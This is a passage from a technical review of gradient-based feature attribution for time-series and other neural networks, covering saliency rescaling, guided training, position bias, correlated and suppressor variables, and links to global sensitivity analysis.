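Architecture had the largest effect on precision and recall, and no attribution method was clearly better than the rest. For the LSTM, removing the cells that the methods selected lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells at random. The methods with the steepest drops in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop did not guarantee a good map.

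The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right features within them. When one feature scored high at a time step, nearly all the others did too, so recall across features was high but precision was low.

To find out why, the researchers gave the same data to an ordinary image network, which treats the table as a picture. Its gradients identified the informative cells, as did those of a temporal convolutional network when the data formed one long series with a single feature. The maps deteriorated only when the model had separate time and feature axes. The researchers concluded that the maps do not separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature, but they left the exact mechanism open. In her thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, Ismail (2022) attributes the failures of recurrent networks to vanishing saliency and those of other architectures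 to this lack of separation.

A recurrent network with one hidden unit shows how such mixing can arise. The slope for feature f at step t is w_f × g_t, where w_f is the feature's input weight and g_t is the slope for the hidden unit at that step. Every feature therefore has the same profile over time, scaled by w_f, and a step with a large g_t has high scores for all features with sizeable weights. In larger networks, the profiles can differ between features, but all features at one step still feed into the same hidden units.

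### Whether the sum survives the mixing

A sum over time might still rank features tolerably when the map of individual cells is poor. In the one-unit network, the score of feature f is |w_f| times a total that is the same for every feature, so the ranking follows the input weights even though the map can't show when each feature mattered.

The researchers did not rank whole features by their summed gradients, so the benchmark doesn't establish whether this holds for trained networks. In the closest test, they scored the maps by feature, counting a feature as informative if it carried a signal at any step, and precision was again low. The brain scans give another reason for doubt. Many of the LSTM's largest gradients came from the rest period, which has no information about the task, so a sum over all 48 steps would draw heavily on gradients from that period.

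*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that a flat list of scores can't faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole, even with adjustments for time. It instead proposes a criterion that builds on directed graphs and is connected to Granger causality, which means that the past of one series helps to predict another.

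### Temporal saliency rescaling

The 2020 study proposed a remedy that works with an existing model, called temporal saliency rescaling. It scores time steps and features separately:

1. Compute the gradient map for the original input.
2. Replace all readings at one time step with zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes across all its cells. This total is the step's time score. Repeat for every step.
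3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, replace one feature's reading with zero, recompute the map, and add up the changes again. This gives the feature score. Below the threshold, the feature score is zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the final score for each cell.

The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the temporal convolutional network on two of the layouts. Higher is better.

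| Method | Fixed block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improved plain gradients by 21% and 49%, but the resulting maps were still far from perfect. Rescaling also requires many more backward passes. An average engine flight with 11,300 steps and 17 features needs about 98,000 passes if 45% of the time steps pass the threshold. Ismail and colleagues suggest masking each feature over the whole sequence instead of at single steps, which would reduce this to about 11,300.

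Researchers still use rescaling. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with integrated gradients to analyse lung scans. In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2025) tested the same combination on forecasts of electricity use and road traffic, where nobody knows the informative cells in advance. Among 11 methods, the combination ranked fourth on electricity and third on traffic, while integrated gradients without rescaling ranked sixth and fourth, respectively.

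The improvement depended on the test. When Islam and Fox masked everything except the top-scoring cells, rescaling preserved the original forecast better in all eight combinations of model and dataset. When they masked only the top-scoring cells, those chosen by plain integrated gradients changed the forecast more in seven of the eight, which suggests they were more influential. The rescaled version was too slow to run on their largest model. Their own method, which came first on both datasets, keeps the separate time and feature scores but measures changes in the forecast instead of in a gradient map.

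*TIMING* (2025) also finds that integrated gradients do remarkably well against newer time-series methods. It argues that earlier comparisons undervalued them by masking many important cells at once, which lets positive and negative effects cancel.

### Saliency-guided training

Another approach is to train the model to have gradients that are easier to interpret. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) does this by repeatedly replacing the cells that have the smallest gradients with random values during training. It penalises the model if its output changes, which encourages the model to ignore those cells.

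They tested this on the synthetic benchmark. The next table shows the results for plain gradients, as the difference from a random ranking. A value below zero means the gradients did no better than chance.

| Architecture | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
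| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.102 | 0.104 |

Guided training helped most where gradients already worked to some extent. It did not raise precision above chance for the LSTM or the transformer. In a separate test with early, middle and late signals, however, it removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. Training an image classifier this way took about 3.3 times as long. Like input-cell attention, the method produces a new model, so it can't explain an existing one.

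### State-space models

State-space models, an alternative to transformers for long sequences, are recurrent models that update their state by a linear rule. In Mamba, a widely used example, how much of the old state carries over at each step depends on the current input. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that in one layer of such a model, the gradient of an output with respect to an earlier input shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. They measured this decay in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training.

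The largest share of the gradient that can survive each step determines how fast gradients shrink. If that share is 0.9999, about 32% of the gradient would remain after an engine flight of average length, so the proof does not rule out long memory.

Two further experiments tested whether early inputs lose their influence. In one, the team hid a false statement in a long document and asked language models to retrieve it. A 7-billion-parameter Mamba model did worse when the statement was near the beginning, while a transformer of similar size did about equally well wherever the statement was. A low gradient for such early passages correctly indicates that the Mamba model makes little use of them.

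In the other experiment, the models classified small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and the researchers corrupted the first or last 32.

| Model | Accuracy, clean image | Last 32 pixels corrupted | First 32 pixels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| RWKV, another recurrent model | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
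| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards recent inputs. But if the pixels run row by row, the last 32 are only the bottom row of the image, which can't be enough to sort ten kinds of object with 67% accuracy. Mamba must also use information from earlier rows. The late pixels can disrupt its answer without being the main basis for it, and a summed gradient can't distinguish between these two roles.

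The decay also depends on how the model forms its output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out that image models of this kind usually average the outputs of all steps, so an early input's effects on many outputs add up. In a linear model that keeps 90% of its state per step for 60 steps, the slope of the summed outputs is almost 10 for the first reading and only 1 for the last, so the bias now favours early readings.

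Multiplying gradients by inputs doesn't solve the problem by itself. *MambaLRP* (2024) starts from a method equivalent to gradient times input and finds that several of Mamba's layers need special rules for the explanations to be faithful.

### Transformers and long inputs

Attention connects distant rows directly, but gradients in transformers still depend on position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies language models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly over these tokens. The first tokens can therefore reach the output by more routes than later ones, and the difference grows with every layer. With two layers, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through the text is proportional to ln(1/x), which is 4.6 at x = 0.01 and 0.69 at x = 0.5. The last token also has a direct route,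 because each layer adds its result to its input.

The result is a U-shaped curve, with large gradients at both ends and small ones in the middle. Chowdhury found it in an untrained 24-layer model, where it can't reflect anything the model has learned about content. The overall shape remained after training, with extra peaks at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury doesn't claim that gradient size measures how well a model retrieves information.

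*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar curves often appeared across 30 combinations of trained model and dataset. Its theoretical predictions matched both the gradients and the effects of blanking out tokens. This suggests that gradients are small in the middle of a text at least partly because trained models depend less on it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that many ways of encoding position also favour nearby tokens, so the balance between the two ends of the text varies with the model's design. A classifier in which every row can attend to every other row lacks the restriction that favours early tokens, so these results don't carry over directly to it.

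Summed gradients have also done poorly on long texts. *TracLLM* (2025) traces a language model's answer to passages in its input. It tests a method that adds up the absolute gradients for each token and then for each passage, as a feature ranking adds them up over time. The paper finds the gradients noisy and the results suboptimal. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, plain gradients scored 10.8 for faithfulness on short factual prompts, but −3.3 on reading comprehension and 0.06 on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

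For models with an output at every step, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examined the maps for consecutive outputs in patients with circulatory failure. It found that they did not retain the contributions of earlier time steps, so a doctor could not use them to trace how the warning signs had developed.

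## Correlated inputs: shared credit, proxies and noise-cancelling features

The fourth premise is that it makes sense to change one reading while holding the others fixed, and that an analyst can credit the effects to separate features. But measurements rarely vary alone. When an aircraft climbs, air pressure, air temperature and most engine readings change together, so the training data contain little evidence about what the output should be if only one of them changes.

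### Duplicated features

Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, and the correct output is that reading plus 0.8 times a pressure. A linear model gets this right with any two thermometer weights that add up to 1.

| Thermometer weights | Score of thermometer 1 | Score of thermometer 2 | Score of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (5, −4) | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

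Pressure ranks second in one model, first in another and last in the third, although all three make the same predictions on all the data. Each ranking is correct for its own model, because the models would behave differently if one thermometer failed. But no test on ordinary data can show which model is best.

The starting weights can decide which thermometer ranks higher. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts both thermometer weights by the same amount at every step because both multiply the same reading, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, and the order is reversed.

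Real sensors are never perfect copies of each other. If each thermometer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output error has a standard deviation of 0.10 for the weights (1, 0), 0.07 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.64 for (5, −4). Enough training would rule out the third model but would only weakly favor the second over the first.

Penalties on large weights also affect the choice of weights. For exact copies, a penalty on squared weights favours (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0), while the lasso, which penalises absolute weights, is indifferent between them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. They found that the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, spreads credit among the correlated features instead. A ranking can therefore reflect a training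 setting that the analyst chose without considering its effect on feature importance.

### Lagged copies and slow variables

In sequence data, a feature can also duplicate another feature's past. Suppose a second thermometer sits further along the engine and shows every temperature five seconds late. A model that needs the temperature from five seconds ago can either store the first thermometer's reading or use the current reading from the second thermometer. Using the current reading is easier for a recurrent network that forgets quickly, so the second thermometer may rank first.

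Successive readings of a slowly changing feature are also near-duplicates of one another. Suppose a linear model has a separate weight for each of the 11,300 readings in an average flight, and one feature is constant during each flight. Training then leaves the differences between that feature's weights at their initial values. If these leftover differences are each 0.001 in size with random signs, they add 11.3 to the feature's summed-gradient score. Yet raising all the feature's readings by 1 would typically change the output by only about 0.1 through them.

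Slowly changing variables often act as proxies for the season. Suppose algal blooms in a lake depend on daylight, which nobody recorded. A model can use water temperature to infer the time of year, and temperature will then rank highly even if it has no effect on the algae. The gradient correctly shows that the model depends on temperature, but the ranking omits daylight because it was not an input.

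Several such proxies can also split the credit. If five slow variables track the season and equally share its total weight of 1, each scores 0.2. Rainfall, with a weight of 0.5, then ranks first, although the season matters twice as much. The marine study mentioned earlier also warns about correlated predictors.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can help a model even though it contains no information about the answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example:

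x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the signal, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and η is noise. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals z. Both slopes have a magnitude of 1, so the features tie in the ranking. But x₂ alone is noise, so a model that had only x₂ would perform no better than chance. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps by cancelling noise in another input.

In an engine, x₁ could be a turbine temperature that depends on both wear and the weather, and x₂ the outside air temperature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to detect an unusually high reading.

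Suppressors can outrank the informative feature. In a more general version of the example, both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

|w₂| / |w₁| = |c| s₁ / s₂

With one set of values that Wilming and colleagues use in their illustrations (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5), the weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so the suppressor ranks first by absolute weight. They add that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large as the other feature's.

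Multiplying each score by its feature's standard deviation gives 0.94 and 0.50, which puts the informative feature first. This doesn't always work, because one suppressor can remove noise from several sensors. Suppose two sensors measure independent signals, each with a variance of 1, both sensors contain the same noise with a variance of 4, and the output is the sum of the signals. The model must subtract the noise twice, so the scaled scores are 2.2 for each sensor and 4 for the suppressor. Altitude and throttle position affect most engine sensors, so they could rank highly for this reason alone.

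Suppressors also occur in nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and noise d. The features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

The slopes of this product are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. If both signals follow a standard normal distribution, the average absolute slopes are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.13, so x₃, which is pure noise, ranks first.

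### Weights and activation patterns

In 2014 Haufe and others proposed a way to convert the weights of a linear model into what they called an activation pattern. As Gjølbye and colleagues explain, the weights describe how to recover the signal from the measurements, while the pattern describes how the signal appears in the measurements. For a model with one output ŷ, the pattern for feature j is

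a_j = Cov(x_j, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. In the example with z and η, the output equals z. Its covariance with x₁ is 1 and with x₂ is 0, so the pattern is (1, 0), whereas the weights are (1, −1).

The conversion also removes the ambiguity between the duplicated thermometers. All three models give the same output, so both thermometers have the same covariance with it. But the pattern then gives full credit to the second thermometer even when its weight is zero. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies the method to neural recordings to find which cortical areas contributed to a decoder's decisions. Strictly, the pattern shows where activity varies with the decoder's output, which can include areas the decoder ignores.

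Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that a range of attribution methods assign to the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP (a common approximation of Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a linear model around one input) all give it a nonzero score. So do measures based on removing or shuffling a feature, so a high rank for the suppressor would pass many tests of faithfulness.

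Their formula for integrated gradients contains squared readings, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the difference between the reading and the baseline, but this is also nonzero unless the reading equals the baseline.

Four methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero: the activation pattern, two methods that use the average output at each value of a feature, and one that computes Shapley values from each feature's correlation with the target. All four use the correlations in the data, but that isn't enough by itself, because the version of SHAP that takes correlations into account still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

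The analysis covers a linear model with two features. In simulations with more features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found that many methods failed to reject suppressors. The paper adds that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Whether the model uses the suppressor

One could reply that the model does use x₂. Its weight is −1, and the model would be less accurate without it, so a method that gives x₂ a score of zero would misdescribe the model's calculation.

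Whether the gradient is wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the outside air warms by one degree, both temperatures rise and the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If only the air thermometer reads one degree too high, the output falls by 1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of the faulty thermometer, so it suits an engineer who wants to know which sensors must be accurate. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that warm weather affects the diagnosis or that air temperature is a sign of wear.

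Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of attribution require more than a description of the model's calculation. They propose, as a minimum condition, that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, a doctor might reject a good model because it appears to rely on an irrelevant measurement. They also consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. These two cases call for opposite responses, but the weight alone doesn't show which one applies.

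Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values. One version changes features independently of each other and describes the model, while the other accounts for their correlations and describes the data. When they set each loan applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the first version's ranking. This was inevitable because, in a linear model, the first version's score is exactly the change that the test measures.

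In their second, more informative test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso model to predict them. The version that describes the data found more of the 40 genes, because it also gives credit to genes that the lasso left out but that correlate with genes it used. A summed gradient belongs with the version that describes the model, since it measures the effect of changing each input while holding the rest fixed.

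### Feature leakage

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether inputs with large gradients are the ones that distinguish the classes. They ranked the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels of each image, and another on only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

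For a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels that the gradients ranked highest were more informative than those they ranked lowest. For one trained on pictures of clothing, the gradients did no better than a random ranking at most settings. For larger networks trained on two sets of everyday photographs, the lowest-ranked pixels were more informative than the highest-ranked ones whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels.

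Correlated inputs weaken this test. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a new network may succeed using pixels that the original ignored. To avoid this problem, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

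The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients highlighted both the digit and the square. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images.

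They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In each example, the signal appears in one of several candidate blocks, and other blocks never contain it. The network's gradients are equally large for every candidate block and zero for the others.

For rankings of whole features, leakage matters most when explaining a single case. Suppose a fault shows up in the fuel flow in some flights and in a shaft speed in others. Both features may have large gradients in every flight, so a mechanic can't tell which one revealed the fault in a given flight. An average over all flights could still correctly rank both above features that never show the fault. If the fault always appears in the same sensor but at different times, leakage only spreads the gradient within that sensor's column.

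Adversarially robust training largely removed the leakage. This method trains a network on inputs slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. The gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, and in the tests on real images the top-ranked pixels were consistently more informative than the bottom-ranked ones. Training against larger alterations strengthened the effect. Like saliency-guided training, however, this method produces a new model.

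*Feature salience* (2026) describes another source of misplaced credit in images. It compared networks trained with translucent watermarks linked to the class, with watermarks unrelated to the class, and without watermarks. Attributions depended more on how much the watermark stood out than on what the network had learned about it, and they were much lower when small numbers represented bright pixels. Reversing the brightness scale only flips the sign of the gradient in an equivalent model, so the choice of scale should affect gradient times input more than absolute gradients.

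### Gradients along the data manifold

The data manifold is the set of inputs that can realistically occur. For the two thermometers, it is the line x₁ = x₂. The gradient (5, −4) is the sum of a part along this line, (0.5, 0.5), and a part across it, (4.5, −4.5). The gradients of all three thermometer models have the same part along the line. They differ only in the part across it, which describes how the output would change if the thermometers disagreed, and the data contain no such cases.

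The same applies to time. A turbine temperature can't jump by 50 degrees for one second and return to normal the next, but a separate slope for each second describes the effect of this kind of change. In Shah and colleagues' images, the slope for the block with the square describes what would happen if traces of a second digit appeared there, which also never happens in the data.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of an attribution lies along the manifold by dividing the length of that part by the length of the whole. This fraction is 0.71 for the weights (1, 0), 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.11 for (5, −4).

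One study used autoencoders to estimate the manifold of realistic images for six datasets. In one dataset, realistic images could vary in only 10 directions out of 1,024, so a random attribution would have about 0.1 of its length along those directions. Plain gradients aligned with the manifold better than random attributions on every dataset, but worse than integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. During ordinary training, the gradients' alignment got worse as the networks fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training improved it on every dataset.

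Bordt and colleagues suggest that attributions explain more when they lie closer to the data manifold. In a user study, people found such attributions more structured and thought they highlighted the object better, which is evidence that the attributions are plausible. But a model that reacts strongly to impossible inputs has large gradients pointing off the manifold, and removing them makes the attribution less faithful to the model.

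In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that gradients lie along the manifold exactly when the model ignores small changes that lead away from it. This helps explain the effect of robust training. They also state that the gradients of the best possible classifier are zero for distractors, which they define as parts of the input that are independent of the class.

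That can't be true of every distractor under this definition. In Wilming and colleagues' example, x₂ is independent of the class, but the best possible classifier still gives it a nonzero weight. The claim holds if the distractor is also independent of the informative part. A photograph's background may meet this condition, but lighting that affects both the background and the object does not.

Keeping only the part of the gradient along the manifold doesn't solve the problem of suppressors either. When x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, the data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class. Moving along either line changes only the noise η, so the part of the gradient along the manifold is zero, and the informative feature x₁ gets no credit, just like the suppressor x₂.

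### Scoring correlated features together

One remedy is to give correlated features a joint score. For the two thermometers, adding the absolute slopes gives 1, 1 and 9 for the three models, while adding the signed slopes and then taking the absolute value gives 1 for each. The second method measures the effect of raising both readings together, which is the only change that the data support. If the features have different units, the analyst can first multiply each slope by the amount that feature usually changes when the group moves.

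A joint score can't show which member of the group the model relies on, and it can be badly misleading when features are grouped by correlation and one of them is a suppressor. The features z + η and η are strongly correlated when the noise η is large, so they would be in the same group. Their signed slopes, 1 and −1, then add up to zero, although together the two features determine the output completely. Scoring a group for several typical patterns of change is therefore safer than scoring it for only one.

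Another option is to remove redundant sensors before training, as Wei and colleagues did with aircraft records. Choosing which sensors to keep only by their correlation with the target can work badly. *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026) compares four ways to select inputs for a transformer that predicts one signal from many others. The next table shows the prediction error for each (lower is better).

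| Selection method | Road traffic, 18% of signals kept | Electric car, 2% of signals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.319 | 0.601 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.492 | 0.267 |
| SHAP | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| Relevance learned in training | 0.282 | 0.121 |

On the traffic data, choosing sensors by their correlation with the target was worse than choosing them at random, probably because the most correlated sensors also duplicated each other. Learned relevance did best on both datasets, and the signals it selected for the car agreed well with expert knowledge. But the only check with a known correct answer used 1,000 uncorrelated synthetic signals, so it is unclear how the method divides credit between duplicates.

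### Retraining with several seeds

A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Training the same model with several seeds shows how much a ranking depends on these random choices, provided the analyst reports the spread of the ranks as well as the average.

Suppose half the runs end with the thermometer weights (1, 0) and the other half with (0, 1), while pressure always has a weight of 0.8. Each thermometer ranks first in half the runs and last in the other half, and pressure always ranks second, so all three have an average rank of 2. Only the spread of the ranks across runs shows that the thermometers are interchangeable and that the rank of pressure is stable.

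Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. A strong penalty on squared weights would give (0.5, 0.5) in every run, and pressure would always rank first even though temperature matters more. Retraining doesn't expose suppressors either, because every accurate model has to subtract the noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that this consistency may convince people that a suppressor contains essential information about the target. Changing the penalty or the architecture as well as the seed is a stricter test.

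### Conditional perturbation

Instead of holding the other features fixed, an analyst can let them change as they usually would. If feature j rises by 1, the expected change in a linear model's output is

Σ_k g_k Cov(x_k, x_j) / Var(x_j)

where g_k is the slope for feature k. Each thermometer now scores 1 in all three models. In the suppressor example, let the noise have a variance of 4. When x₂ rises by 1, x₁ also rises by 1, so x₂ scores zero. When x₁ rises by 1, x₂ rises by 0.8 on average, so x₁ scores 0.2. For a linear model, this is the activation pattern in different units. The calculation reuses the existing gradient but needs the covariances between inputs. With 190,000 readings per flight, there are about 18 billion pairs, so in practice the analyst would first have to summarise the readings.

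Shapley values that account for correlations also give credit to features that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit although it was not an input. They note that this can help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through its proxies.

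*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that changing one feature independently of the rest can force the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data when the features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey point out that this approach and the conditional one agree only when the features are independent, and that the conditional one requires an estimate of how all the features vary together.

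Shapley values, which average over many combinations of features, sometimes reduce the distortion caused by correlation but don't remove it, according to *Feature Importance* (2023). Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 1, 2 and 3, where every reading is 1 and the last two features have a correlation of 0.9. The conditional Shapley values of those two features are 2.45 and 2.55, almost equal even though their weights are 2 and 3.

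For nonlinear models, Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which applies the activation pattern around a single input. It fits a linear approximation to the model near that input, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across the training data, giving more weight to nearby examples. In their example with two signals and one noise feature, this reduces the noise feature's score to almost zero.

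They also tested PatternLocal on synthetic images in which smoothed background noise acts as a suppressor. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate, it still beat the other attribution methods on images with smoothed noise, but did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model.

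The researchers chose the settings for each method by comparing its results with the known correct answer. Real engine data has no such answer, so PatternLocal may do worse in practice. It also needs enough similar training examples near the input, and each feature must mean the same thing in all of them. Flights would therefore have to be aligned first, for example by phase, so that a climb is not compared with a descent.

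## From sensitivity to importance and cause

The fifth premise is that the features the model is sensitive to also drive its output, and perhaps the real system. "Drive" can mean at least four things. Suppose the temperature behind the high-pressure turbine ranks first for a turbine-fault diagnosis.

| Claim | Meaning for the engine | Needed beyond a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The output is locally sensitive to the feature | A tiny change in a temperature reading would move the fault logit | Nothing |
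| The feature accounts for much of the output's variation | Differences in temperature explain much of the difference in logits between flights | How the inputs vary, separately and together, and how the model responds over that whole range |
| Changing the feature would change the model's output | A healthy engine's temperature record would change the diagnosis | A specific change and a rerun of the model |
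| Changing the feature would change the real system | Cooling the gas behind the turbine would prevent the fault | An experiment on engines, or causal assumptions that the data can't confirm |

A feature can meet one of these descriptions and fail the others. A sensor that never varies can have a steep slope, and a saturated feature can determine the output with almost no slope. A suppressor variable can change the output without being related to the fault. In fault diagnosis, the fault usually causes the sensor reading. For example, wear on turbine blades raises the temperature, and the model infers the wear from it. Cooling the thermometer might change the diagnosis, but it would not repair the blades.

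Whether changing the input would change the model's output is also a causal question, but anyone with the model can answer it by running the model on the changed input. Causal questions about the engine itself are harder to answer. Sarpong and Commey classify all gradient-based attributions as associational. They add that these attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions.

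Some researchers who sum gradients state this limit. Sujichantararat, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI for Monitoring Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy*, applied an image network that predicts what a breast scan would look like with a contrast agent. For each of six input scans, they summed the absolute gradients over the tumour. Each scan's average share of the total ranged only from 14% to 19%, and they warn against reading these shares as evidence of causal importance. In one patient, the network missed the tumour and highlighted a bruise instead. The false highlight matched a bright area on the scan with the lowest average share, which suggests that a low-ranked input can still cause a serious error.

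### Average gradients in sensitivity analysis

Engineers who work with slow computer simulations have long needed to know which inputs they can ignore. In 1991 Morris proposed changing one input at a time by a sizeable step Δ, from many random starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect:

EE_i = [G(x_1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_d) − G(x_1, …, x_d)] / Δ

Here G is the simulation's output and d is the number of inputs. Morris used the mean of these effects to measure an input's overall influence, and their standard deviation to detect interactions and curved responses. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so Campolongo and colleagues later averaged the absolute effects. Kucherenko and Iooss (*Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, 2014) point out that as Δ shrinks, this average becomes the mean absolute gradient. A gradient ranking scores a single reading by this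 same mean, taken over examples. A sensor's summed-gradient score adds up these means over its time steps.

Sobol and Kucherenko used squared gradients instead:

ν_i = mean of (∂G/∂x_i)²

They related ν_i to the input's total share of the output's variance, S_i. This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were fixed, so it includes interactions. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1,

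S_i ≤ ν_i / (π² V)

where V is the variance of the output. For independent normal inputs, the input's own variance replaces 1/π². Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the bound to many other distributions, still assuming independent inputs. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no such bound, as *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes.

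The inequality implies that an input whose gradients are tiny everywhere must have a small share of the variance, so the analyst can safely drop it, but large gradients do not guarantee a large share. Kucherenko and Iooss state that rankings by ν_i and by S_i can differ greatly for highly nonlinear models, though they agree for linear functions and can agree for products.

Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on a function with 20 inputs, only the first ten of which have any real influence. The bound separated the two groups, with values of at most 1.4% for the last ten inputs and at least 2.9% for the first ten. But it ranked the influential inputs poorly. The input with the largest true share, 19.2%, had only the fifth-largest bound. An input with a share of 5.5%, ninth in the true order, had the second-largest bound, at 153%, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 100%.

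In a simple flood model with eight inputs, the river's flow rate accounts for 35% of the variance in the overflow, more than any other input, yet it ranked seventh by raw mean squared gradient. The gradient reflects the effect of a one-unit change, which is tiny for a flow rate that varies between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second. Multiplying each input's mean squared gradient by the constant for that input's distribution moved the flow rate to first place and put the four influential inputs in the top four.

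The bound uses squared gradients, whereas the summed-gradient score uses absolute ones. Kucherenko and Iooss show that the mean squared gradient ν_i satisfies ν_i ≤ C × (mean absolute gradient), where C is the steepest slope anywhere. A small mean absolute gradient therefore guarantees a small share only if C is not too large.

Sampling can also miss a steep slope, so small gradients in a sample don't prove that gradients are small everywhere. Suppose the output is σ(1000(x − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function and x is uniform between 0 and 1. The output jumps from about 0 to about 1 near x = 0.5, and x explains all of the output's variance. Yet the slope exceeds 0.01 in only 2.3% of the range. With 20 random examples, there is a 63% chance that every slope in the sample is below 0.01.

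### A steep feature with almost no effect

The opposite error, a steep slope on an unimportant feature, can come from a small, rapid ripple like the one described for loss gradients:

f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 sin(1000 x_2)

Both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The slope for x_1 is always 1, and the slope for x_2 is 10 cos(1000 x_2), which ranges from −10 to 10.

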